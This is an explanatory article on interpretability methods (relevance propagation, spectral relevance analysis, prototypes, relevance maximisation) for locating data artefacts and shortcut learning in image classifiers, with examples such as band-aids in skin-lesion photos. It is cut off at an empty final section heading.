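# Finding the parts of a neural network that encode data artefacts

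## Data artefacts and the places a network can store them

A neural network classifier learns to use whatever features of its labelled training examples help to predict the label. Some of these features are data artefacts, which correlate with the label because of how people collected the data, not because of the task. Examples include the rulers that clinicians lay beside suspicious moles and a hospital's watermark on its X-rays. To find the parts of a trained network that encode artefacts, researchers draw on explainable AI, which develops methods for showing what drives a model's predictions, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computation inside the model.

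### The band-aid case

A well-known example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions, a common training set for melanoma detectors. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from it for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. Coloured elliptical patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call the patches band-aids, while Nauta's group takes them for colour calibration charts. In either case, a network can learn to use the patches to classify images as benign.

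Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 90.2% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and 75.0% of the benign ones (its specificity). Those two figures don't show whether the patches affected its predictions. The group then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, and the network's prediction changed on 69.5% of the images. Filling the same spots with synthetic skin caused no comparable drop, so the patch itself caused the errors, rather than the loss of the pixels under it.

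Testing did not reveal this because a random split gives the test images the same correlation as the training images. No malignant test image has a patch, so the rule "patch means benign" is never wrong there. The rule may even improve the test results, since specificity was 0.999 on benign images with patches.

Comparing test scores with and without the patch images is also misleading, because the scores barely differ between networks that could learn the shortcut in training and networks that could not. Specificity falls to 0.537 when the patch images are left out. But when Nauta's group retrained the network with the patches painted out of the training images, it also did much worse without patch images in the test set (0.586) than with them (0.775). Patches seem to appear in images that are easy to classify anyway. The figures from Rieger and colleagues fit this reading. Their ordinary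 network scored an AUC (a threshold-free measure of how well a classifier ranks malignant above benign) of 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 without patch images, while a network that never saw a patch in training scored 0.93 and 0.88.

Pasted patches do separate them, but not cleanly. The retrained network still flipped on 33.5% of the malignant images, perhaps because patches were now unfamiliar to it, so unfamiliarity may also explain some of the original 69.5%. The problem persists in newer models. In *S²COPE* (2026), a simple classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model misclassified 74.9% of the malignant ISIC images it had classified correctly before a patch was added.

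### Spurious correlations and Clever Hans

The link between patch and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical association between a feature and the label that does not hold outside the dataset. A model that makes correct predictions by relying on an artefact shows Clever Hans behaviour, which many papers call shortcut learning. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them.

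*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that relied on a data artefact in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A deep network and an older type of classifier built on Fisher vectors both reached excellent accuracy on horses, but the older one relied mostly on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply, while the deep network's output hardly moved. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from car to horse.

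The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation more formally, as any correlation between the label and an input feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. This is broader than the usage above because it includes world-induced correlations, such as the tendency of waterbirds to appear over water, as well as sampling-induced ones, which arise from selection or measurement. Data artefacts are sampling-induced. Under this definition, relevance depends on the task. Someone sorting birds by habitat would count the water as signal, so no algorithm can determine from the data alone whether the water is relevant.

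Models can rely on a shortcut even when valid features are available, because training supplies only images and labels and doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. According to the survey, training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn, and a shortcut often carries less noise than the features that matter. For example, a bright green ellipse is a cleaner signal than an irregular lesion border.

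### Kinds of artefact

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes localised artefacts from diffuse ones, a difference that determines how one can look for them. A localised artefact, such as a ruler, band-aid or timestamp, has an outline, so a heatmap can highlight it and a researcher can cut it out or paste it elsewhere. Diffuse artefacts, such as a shift in brightness or a tint from a particular scanner, affect every pixel, so there is no region to highlight or crop.

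Some artefacts, such as a device's watermark, are irrelevant to the task. Others have a medical meaning but do not cause the outcome. Dermatologists draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, so ink may correlate with severity, but it does not make a lesion malignant. Correlations like this are easier to excuse because they have a sensible explanation. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) separates the effect of ink from that of the lesion by adding four purple dots at random positions to synthetic skin images and recording the average change in the log-probability that the model assigns to "malignant".

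An artefact can also overlap valid evidence in the image, as when a patch covers part of the lesion. Masking the artefact then removes both, so Nauta's group discarded 131 of its 492 malignant test images. Entanglement is harder to deal with because it arises inside the model. Pahde's group gives the example of colour patterns that indicate melanoma and natural variation in skin tone, which a network may represent together even when they don't overlap in the photograph. Suppressing one can then harm the other, and this loss of valid features is called collateral damage.

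### Activation and relevance

Researchers look inside a network by cutting it at some layer $l$. The layers up to the cut form a feature extractor $a_l$, which turns an input $x$ into $m$ numbers. The layers after it form a head $\tilde f$, which turns those numbers into a prediction, so $f(x) = \tilde f(a_l(x))$. Each of the $m$ coordinates is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a channel, which produces a grid of values that researchers often reduce to its maximum or mean.

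A high activation shows that a neuron has found something in the input. It does not show that the find mattered to the prediction. For that one needs relevance, a score for how much an input feature or a neuron contributed to a particular prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, computes it backwards from the output. The output's relevance is the prediction $f(x)$ itself. Each neuron $k$ then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

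$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. The relevance of $i$ is the sum of the relevance it receives from the neurons above it.

A small example shows how relevance is calculated. Neurons A, B and C have activations 1, 2 and 1 and feed two neurons, P and Q, with no bias terms. The weights into P are 3, 0.5 and 0, so P takes the value 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The weights into Q are 0, 1.5 and −1, so Q takes the value 0 + 3 − 1 = 2. P and Q feed the output with weights 1 and 0.5, so the output is 4 + 1 = 5. P therefore has relevance 4 and Q has relevance 1.

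| Neuron | Activation | Share of P's 4 | Share of Q's 1 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 × 3/2 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 × (−1)/2 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The relevances add up to the output, 5. B is the most active neuron, but A is the most relevant. If the output were the score for "benign" and A fired on band-aids, the relevances in the last column would show that the network relied on band-aids, but the activations would not. C's negative relevance means it counted against the prediction.

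The sum is a weak check, however. Bach and colleagues give a rule that satisfies it exactly but assigns every input the same sign as the output, which is wrong when some inputs clearly count against the output. The formula above also becomes unstable when its denominator nears zero. A common fix, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, but *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists it among the few rules that lose exact conservation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under some rules, a feature with no influence on the output can still receive relevance. A heatmap that highlights a band-aid is therefore a reason to run an experiment and should not replace one.

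### From single predictions to components

LRP gives a local explanation, which covers one prediction on one input. People have to inspect the heatmaps, and they miss some artefacts. The deep network in the horse study also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue for that class. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only with spectral relevance analysis, which groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity.

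A global explanation describes what a component of the model does across inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local attribution, which is used to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic work, which is used to explain how it solves a general class of problems. A mechanistic explanation should let a researcher predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, such as a malignant lesion next to a band-aid. The paper's method is to decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and then validate the description, returning to the start if validation fails. Under this method, researchers can either start from the parts and work out what each does, which suits an artefact nobody has thought of yet, or start from a known concept and look for the parts that encode it.

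### Neurons, directions and circuits

A substructure is any part of a model that one can single out, and each candidate rests on an assumption about how networks store information.

The simplest hypothesis is that a single neuron encodes the artefact. The concept would then lie along one coordinate of the layer, so that one channel fires on band-aids and little else. A practical advantage of this hypothesis is that one can check every neuron. Such neurons sometimes exist. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) cites work on image generators that found neurons for trees and for windows, and confirmed their role by switching them on and off. But the hypothesis often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

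The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and keeping only a few active at once. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. When only the first concept is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first. When the second and third are present together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but all three concepts affect the first neuron, which makes it polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether networks really use superposition or whether it is just a useful way to think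 about them.

This motivates looking for concepts in directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The approach assumes that concepts are linear, meaning that more of a concept gives a larger value along its direction and that two concepts together add up. A good deal of evidence supports the weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts are linear. Researchers have shown that the strong form, that all concepts are linear, is false for some models. Mueller and colleagues point to language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Directions are also harder to search than neurons, because a layer has finitely many neurons but infinitely many directions. Finding useful directions takes either labelled examples, as with concept activation vectors, or an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder, which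 learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Searching for one assumes that a small subgraph is enough to produce the behaviour, even with the rest of the network fixed at neutral values. For the band-aid, the circuit would be the route from the early detectors of coloured ellipses to the "benign" output. A circuit explains more than a neuron or a direction because it covers how the artefact reaches the prediction as well as where the network encodes it.

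Redundancy makes artefacts harder to locate. Several neurons may encode the same concept, so a search that finds one may miss the others. Redundancy can also make the results of ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, a mean or another fixed value, misleading. Mueller's group describes language models in which researchers ablated an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) and other heads took over its function. If a prediction survives the removal of a supposed artefact neuron, the network may not be using the artefact, or other neurons may encode it too.

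### Encoded or used

A layer encodes an artefact if one can read the artefact from the layer's activations. The network uses that encoding if changing it changes the prediction. Many false alarms come from treating evidence that an artefact is encoded as evidence that it is used.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show that a network can encode an artefact in its early layers without carrying it through to its output. They trained ten skin-cancer networks, inserting a microscope artefact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and then measured how much of the variation in each layer the artefact accounted for. They ran every network on the same audit images, some of which contained the artefact. Because it was present in these images, the early layers encoded it both in the clean network, trained without the artefact, and in a network trained with it in 40% of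 melanoma images. The clean network filtered it out from four layers before the output onwards, while the other network carried it through to the final score. Across the ten networks, the artefact's share of the importance at the final score rose from about 0% to 43%.

The usual tools were much worse at telling the networks apart. Rane and colleagues applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from the activations, to the clean network while raising the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total, even though the network had not seen the artefact in training. Concept activation vectors also gave the artefact high scores throughout. With the team's own method, the score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. That method is still a linear summary of variation,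 and on simulated images with known answers its error at the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for the best rival. This is a real improvement, but the method can't yet settle the question for any single model, and showing that a network uses an artefact requires an intervention.

The work therefore follows a fixed order. Researchers first look for a suspected artefact, usually by finding groups of inputs or components that behave differently from the rest. A domain expert has to judge the result, because an unusual strategy can be valid for a rare kind of case. Researchers then locate the neuron, direction or circuit that encodes the artefact. Finally, they change only that substructure and check whether predictions change on images with the artefact and stay the same on images without it.

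## Grouping explanations to surface an unknown artefact

Researchers who don't know which artefact they are looking for can't paste it into test images or search for its neuron. Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow and easy to get wrong, as the aeroplane padding showed. Researchers can instead compute heatmaps for many images and group the heatmaps by similarity. If a network recognises most horses by their shape and some by a tag in the corner, the heatmaps of the tagged pictures should resemble each other and differ from the rest. Someone then has to look through a handful of groups instead of thousands of images.

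### Why activations are not enough

Looking for images with unusual activations, without using explanations, would be simpler. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They added a grey patch, three pixels square, to 25% of the aeroplane images and trained a simple convolutional network on the result. For comparison, they trained another network on data with a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in the training set. To create the backdoor, they added the same patch to 10% of all the images and relabelled those images as aeroplanes.

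They then gave each image labelled "aeroplane" an outlier score:

$$s_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the image's activations, $\bar a$ is their average over the class and $v$ is the direction in which they vary most. The score identified the backdoored images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but for the artefact its AUC was barely above the chance level of 0.5.

The likely reason is that a backdoored "aeroplane" is a picture of a frog or a truck, and only the patch connects it to its label, so it sits far from the real aeroplanes. An aeroplane with a patch still has wings and sky, so the patch adds only a little variation to a class that already varies a lot. Relevance should help because it gives less weight to variation that doesn't affect the prediction. The experiment is narrow, though. Both networks had less than 50% accuracy on clean validation images, and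 the experiment included only one activation-based score.

### Spectral relevance analysis, step by step

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The method works on one class at a time, because heatmaps from several classes would mostly group by class. The analyst uses relevance propagation to compute one heatmap per image for that class's score, then shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size so they are faster to compare.

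The analyst then builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point with links to its nearest neighbours, the few heatmaps most similar to it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

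The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls as the heatmaps become less alike. Pairs that are not neighbours get a strength of zero.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix computed from these links:

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

$S$ contains all the link strengths, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the graph consists of separate pieces with no links between them, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each piece. If weak links join the pieces, one of these eigenvalues stays at zero and the others rise slightly. The analyst sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for the eigengap, a large jump from one to the next. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.

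For example, a set of six heatmaps might have three centred on a horse and three on a tag. Each heatmap has a link of strength 1 to the other two in its group, and a single link of strength 0.1 joins the groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.03, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52. The jump after 0.03 suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.03 has entries 1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1 and −1, and the sign of each entry shows which cluster the heatmap belongs to.

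Real data are less tidy, so the analyst takes the first few eigenvectors, which give each image a short row of numbers called its spectral embedding. The analyst then clusters these rows with an ordinary algorithm such as k-means. The graph helps because k-means alone works badly on clusters with irregular shapes. A person then looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decides whether the strategy behind them is valid.

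When Lapuschkin's group ran SpRAy on the horse images and the older Fisher vector classifier, it produced four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag presumably forms two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same size puts it in different places. A person still has to decide whether the hurdles count as an artefact.

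Large eigengaps in the aeroplane class suggested that the deep network was relying on an artefact. The group then changed how it padded the images, and the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the suspicion. Comparing prediction scores could not have separated these strategies, because a model can give the same score to a horse it recognises by a tag and one it recognises by shape.

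SpRAy assumes that the model's explanations differ between images with and without the artefact, that enough images have the artefact to form a cluster, and that the person inspecting the cluster will recognise what its members have in common.

### Tests on coloured digits and ImageNet

To test whether explanations do differ, Anders and colleagues added an artefact to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In each of ten versions of the dataset, they gave 20% of the images of a single digit a distinctive colour and left everything else white. They trained one network per version, and each reached 98% to 99% accuracy on clean validation images. To see how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every validation image and measured the accuracy again.

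They then ran SpRAy on the coloured digit's class, with four neighbours per heatmap and two eigenvectors, and split the result into two clusters. They computed a separability score, $\tau$, using Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them.

The method worked for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The coloured and white images separated clearly, $\tau$ was high, and accuracy on the fully coloured images fell below 30%. For 2 and 4, the network had barely learned the colour, if at all, and the clusters did not separate. The method missed the artefact for 8, where $\tau$ stayed near zero even though the network often misclassified coloured digits as an 8. For 1, $\tau$ was high although colouring the images caused comparatively few misclassifications, so a clear split between clusters does not prove that an artefact has much effect on predictions.

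The one miss in ten came on an easy test, where the colour covered the whole digit, looked the same every time and appeared in a fifth of the class. Delzer and Bender also got two distinct clusters when they coloured half of the zeros red, but few real artefacts are so uniform or so common.

ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes, which is too many to read a list of eigenvalues for each. Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by $\tau$ instead. To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged by eye whether each contained a likely artefact. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artefact. In the other two groups the score was close to useless, and some classes with very low scores contained artefacts too. A high $\tau$ is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a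 low $\tau$ doesn't rule out an artefact. The judgements also reflect the researchers' own sense of what belongs in a class.

The clusters were often easy to interpret. One group of garbage trucks shared a watermark. Pictures of stoles included a cluster of mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. Pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle. The "laptop" class scored high because it contained many near copies of one image.

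### Artefacts that move around the image

SpRAy compares input heatmaps pixel by pixel, which is a weakness when an artefact's position varies between images. Suppose a network relies on a ruler in two skin images, but the ruler lies along the left edge in one and along the top in the other. Their heatmaps barely overlap, so SpRAy treats them as no more alike than a heatmap of a ruler and a heatmap of a lesion. Input heatmaps therefore suit artefacts that stay in one place, such as a watermark or a border.

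Using relevance scores from hidden layers can avoid this problem. Relevance propagation already scores every neuron on its way to the pixels. In a convolutional network, a channel that responds to ruler markings responds to them anywhere in the image. If the analyst keeps only the channel's highest relevance and discards its position, both ruler images get a high value for the same channel, so SpRAy can group them.

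Pahde and colleagues compared the two approaches on a ResNet50, a standard image network, which they had trained to detect melanoma on the ISIC 2019 images. The rulers were already in the data, and they had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to some of the melanoma images. They analysed only the melanoma class and used the angle between explanations as the measure of distance. For the hidden-layer version, they took relevances after the third of the network's four main blocks and kept the maximum of each channel.

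Grouping input heatmaps isolated the circle, which always surrounds the lesion in much the same way. Grouping hidden-layer relevances isolated both the circle, in a more varied set of images, and the ruler. The ruler images were scattered across the whole map of input heatmaps. The comparison supports the reasoning about position, but the group identified the clusters by eye on two-dimensional maps and already knew that the data contained rulers and circles.

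The same group found that SpRAy could also reveal an artefact with no outline. They brightened chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so that brightness predicted the diagnosis, and SpRAy easily detected this artefact. The change in brightness presumably altered the overall pattern of relevance.

Deeper layers do not always separate the clusters better. Anders and colleagues measured $\tau$ at the input and several hidden layers of a VGG16 network for three ImageNet classes. For laptops and mountain bikes, the clusters separated best at the input. The top laptop cluster showed the same laptop from the same angle with different pictures on its lid, and the images in the top mountain bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark. For swimming trunks, the clusters separated best at the fourth layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and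 the artefact, bare male upper bodies, appeared only in the third most distinct of the 32 clusters. An analyst therefore has to try several layers and inspect more than the most distinct cluster.

### Prototypes and artefacts that dominate a class

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced, also group hidden-layer relevances but replace the graph with a statistical model. The analyst computes a vector $\nu$ for every training image in class $k$, with one relevance score per channel, and treats each channel as a concept. PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to these vectors:

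$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Each term in the sum is a bell-shaped cluster with centre $\mu_i$, spread $\Sigma_i$ and weight $\lambda_i$, which is its share of the class. The centre is a prototype, the average pattern of relevance for one way of reaching the prediction. For melanoma, one prototype might have most of its relevance on channels for irregular borders and another on channels for rulers. The analyst looks at the training images closest to each prototype to work out what it represents.

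A fitted mixture also gives a density for any new image, and a low density means that the network reached its prediction in a way that was rare in training. However, PCX assumes roughly elliptical clusters, whereas SpRAy can handle more irregular shapes.

PCX is particularly useful when an artefact is common. Many searches look for outliers, the explanations that differ most from the rest, but when an artefact is common, the outliers can be the valid explanations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images of a disease carry a timestamp and the network relies on it. The timestamp images form the main cluster, and the outliers are the 100 images without a timestamp, where the network had to use the disease itself. Someone who inspects only the outliers will find valid behaviour and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on an artefact. If every image in the class carries the timestamp, the explanations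 may not split into separate groups.

Pahde and colleagues had a related problem when they grouped neurons instead of images. They added a timestamp to images of the digestive tract and static noise to heart recordings, but the neurons encoding these artefacts did not clearly stand out as unusual. They suggest PCX for such cases because it describes typical strategies as well as rare ones. A prototype that covers 90% of a class can show high relevance on a timestamp without being unusual. With SpRAy, the equivalent precaution is to inspect the largest clusters as carefully as the small, distant ones.

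### Rare artefact groups

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce group labels and found that small groups cause more trouble than large ones. A group label records both an image's class and whether it contains the artefact, for example "malignant with band-aid". Many methods for correcting a model need such labels, but they rarely exist in practice. Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand.

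They used five image tasks, each with a feature that should not affect the answer:

- In synthetic images, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background correlates with it.
- In photographs of faces, the class is whether the person is smiling, and the opacity of a watermark correlates with it.
- In another set of faces, the class is whether the person is blond, and gender correlates with it.
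- In tissue images, the class is whether cancer is present, and the tint typical of one hospital correlates with it.
- In images of ovarian follicles, the class is the stage of growth, and size correlates with it.

For every task except the follicles, they built two versions with 1,000 images each, of which 800 were for training and 200 for validation. The versions differed in how the groups were balanced:

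| Version | Class A, feature absent | Class A, feature present | Class B, feature absent | Class B, feature present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Asymmetric | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

A group with 1% of the images has eight in the training set and two in the validation set. The follicle data kept their natural balance, with the smallest group making up 7.8% of 1,507 images.

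The researchers tried SpRAy with relevances from different layers, different numbers of eigenvectors, several ways of preprocessing and four clustering algorithms. Where automatic clustering failed, they looked at maps of the data and tried to label the clusters by hand. They still reported no results with SpRAy labels for four of the nine datasets, namely the symmetric versions of the smiling and tissue tasks and both versions of the blond task.

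Weak reliance on the feature can't explain all of these failures. The uncorrected networks had worst-group accuracies of 7.3% on the symmetric smiling task and 9.2% on the symmetric tissue task. Both networks used the shortcut heavily, but SpRAy did not give usable labels.

The failures fit the assumption about numbers. SpRAy failed on three of the four symmetric datasets but only one of the four asymmetric ones. In the asymmetric version, half of class A has the feature and half does not, which gives two clusters of 200 training images. In the symmetric version, each class has 392 images of one kind and eight of the other. The nearest-neighbour graph makes the smaller group even harder to separate, because each heatmap is linked to ten neighbours. Each of the eight images must therefore have at least three links to images outside its group, even if the eight are nearly identical.

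SpRAy's performance also depended on the kind of feature. It worked for background brightness in both versions but didn't work for gender in either. A network can infer gender from beards, hairstyles, make-up and face shape, so its heatmaps have no single pattern in common.

Delzer and Bender say that some of the acceptable clusters took extensive tuning to find, and they doubt that someone who did not know about the feature could have found the same ones. They could tell when a setting worked because they knew what the clusters should contain, which someone searching for an unknown artefact would not know.

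### Recognising what a cluster has in common

Even a clean cluster is useful only if someone notices what its images share. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who have not been told what to look for. The study did not test clustering, but its results are relevant to the step where a person reads the heatmaps.

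The researchers used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for arthritis and photographs of dog breeds. They added one of three artefacts to each set: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as spurious if adding the artefact to an image moved the prediction to the class associated with it more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to stay below 10% for all three artefacts. This let them compare explanations from models that relied on the artefact with those from models that did not.

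They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age and the hospital tag follow. The "ideal heatmap" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
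|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the tag was present and the researchers knew about it, the heatmaps highlighted it for spurious models, but also for normal models, with scores that were not much lower. A cluster of heatmaps centred on a tag in SpRAy could therefore come from a model that hardly uses the tag. The four methods did not include layer-wise relevance propagation, so the size of the problem may differ for that method.

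Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the comparison on untagged images that the heatmaps give no warning of an artefact the user does not know about. The numbers are less clear, because the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. Still, a practitioner has no normal model to compare with, and a difference on untagged images would not point to a tag. The blurred background was harder to detect, and the methods struggled even when the researchers knew it was there.

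The group also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. Only some knew about the possible artefacts. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or TCAV, which scores how sensitive a model is to concepts that the user names.

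Among participants who did not know about the artefacts, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The influential training images also lowered the rating of a normal model from 4 to 3, so some of the doubt may have been unrelated to the artefact. Among participants who knew about the artefacts, only TCAV lowered the median for a spurious model to 2.

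SpRAy gives its users more help than this. It works on data that contain the artefact, and it puts the affected images side by side, which makes a shared tag much easier to notice than viewing one image at a time. A dermatologist looking at skin lesions would also have knowledge that the participants lacked. But users could still mistake a cluster of images with slightly blurred backgrounds for ordinary photographs.

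### Models trained without labels

All of these tests used classifiers, which learn from labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanations based on relevance propagation to examine models that learn from unlabelled data, and reports that Clever Hans effects are widespread in them too. One example is factory inspection, where an anomaly detector learns what normal products look like and flags anything different. A detector that relies on the wrong features can systematically miss many kinds of defects.

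However, the cause may be the model's structure rather than the data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the explanations of anomaly detectors with pixel-level markings of the real anomalies and found many cases where a model detected an anomaly for the wrong reason. It attributed this mainly to the structure of the models, which could not represent the problem properly whatever data they received, so removing a watermark from the training images would not fix them. Combining several different detectors reduced the effect and improved the results.

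Grouping explanations is also harder without labels, because there are no classes within which to compare them. Engineers use anomaly detection to check the quality of data that go into other systems, so a detector that relies on the wrong features could let faulty data into those systems.

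## Reading neurons and flagging the unusual ones

SpRAy finds groups of suspicious images, but it doesn't show which part of the network encodes what they have in common. To find that part, researchers can work out what each neuron in a layer responds to and pick out the ones that look like artefact detectors. A layer usually has between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons, so a computer can check them all and produce a short list for a person to review.

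This method works only if the artefact lies along one coordinate of the layer and the neuron at that coordinate has a single meaning (is not polysemantic). The images that researchers use to interpret the neurons must also contain the artefact. For example, researchers can't recognise a neuron that detects rulers if none of the images contain rulers.

### Activation and relevance maximisation

The usual way to interpret a neuron is activation maximisation, which means finding the inputs that excite it most. A convolutional channel has a value $z_i$ at each position $i$, and two common ways to turn these values into one score per image are the sum and the maximum:

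$$T_{\text{sum}}(x)=\sum_i z_i(x),\qquad T_{\max}(x)=\max_i z_i(x)$$

The researcher then ranks a dataset by this score and looks at the top few images. The sum favours images where the concept appears in many places. The maximum favours images with one strong response. This suits a small artefact such as a watermark, although it can be hard to tell which region caused the response.

A neuron can respond strongly to an image without affecting any prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced relevance maximisation, which ranks images by the neuron's relevance for a chosen class. The formulas stay the same, except that the relevance $R_i$ replaces $z_i$.

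Later layers can make the two rankings differ. Suppose neuron S responds to white strokes and neuron N to long unbroken lines. Both feed a text detector T, whose value is S − N, or zero if that is negative. T feeds the score for the class "safe" with a weight of 1.

| Image | S | N | T | Relevance of S for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road marking | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermark | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 × 5/4 = 5 |

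Activation maximisation ranks the road marking first, which suggests that S is a harmless line detector. Relevance maximisation ranks the watermark first, because the network uses white strokes as evidence for "safe" only when they form text. The choice of method matters less near the output. If a neuron feeds directly into the class score, its relevance is its activation times a fixed weight, so the two rankings agree when that weight is positive.

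Relevance also depends on the class. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found several filters (channels) that all responded to buttons and looked redundant. On a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. A fourth filter responded to both pictures but had little or no relevance for either. It mattered for typewriter keyboards. A neuron can therefore encode an artefact for one class and valid evidence for another, and the images that activate it most won't show the difference.

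### Heatmaps for a single neuron

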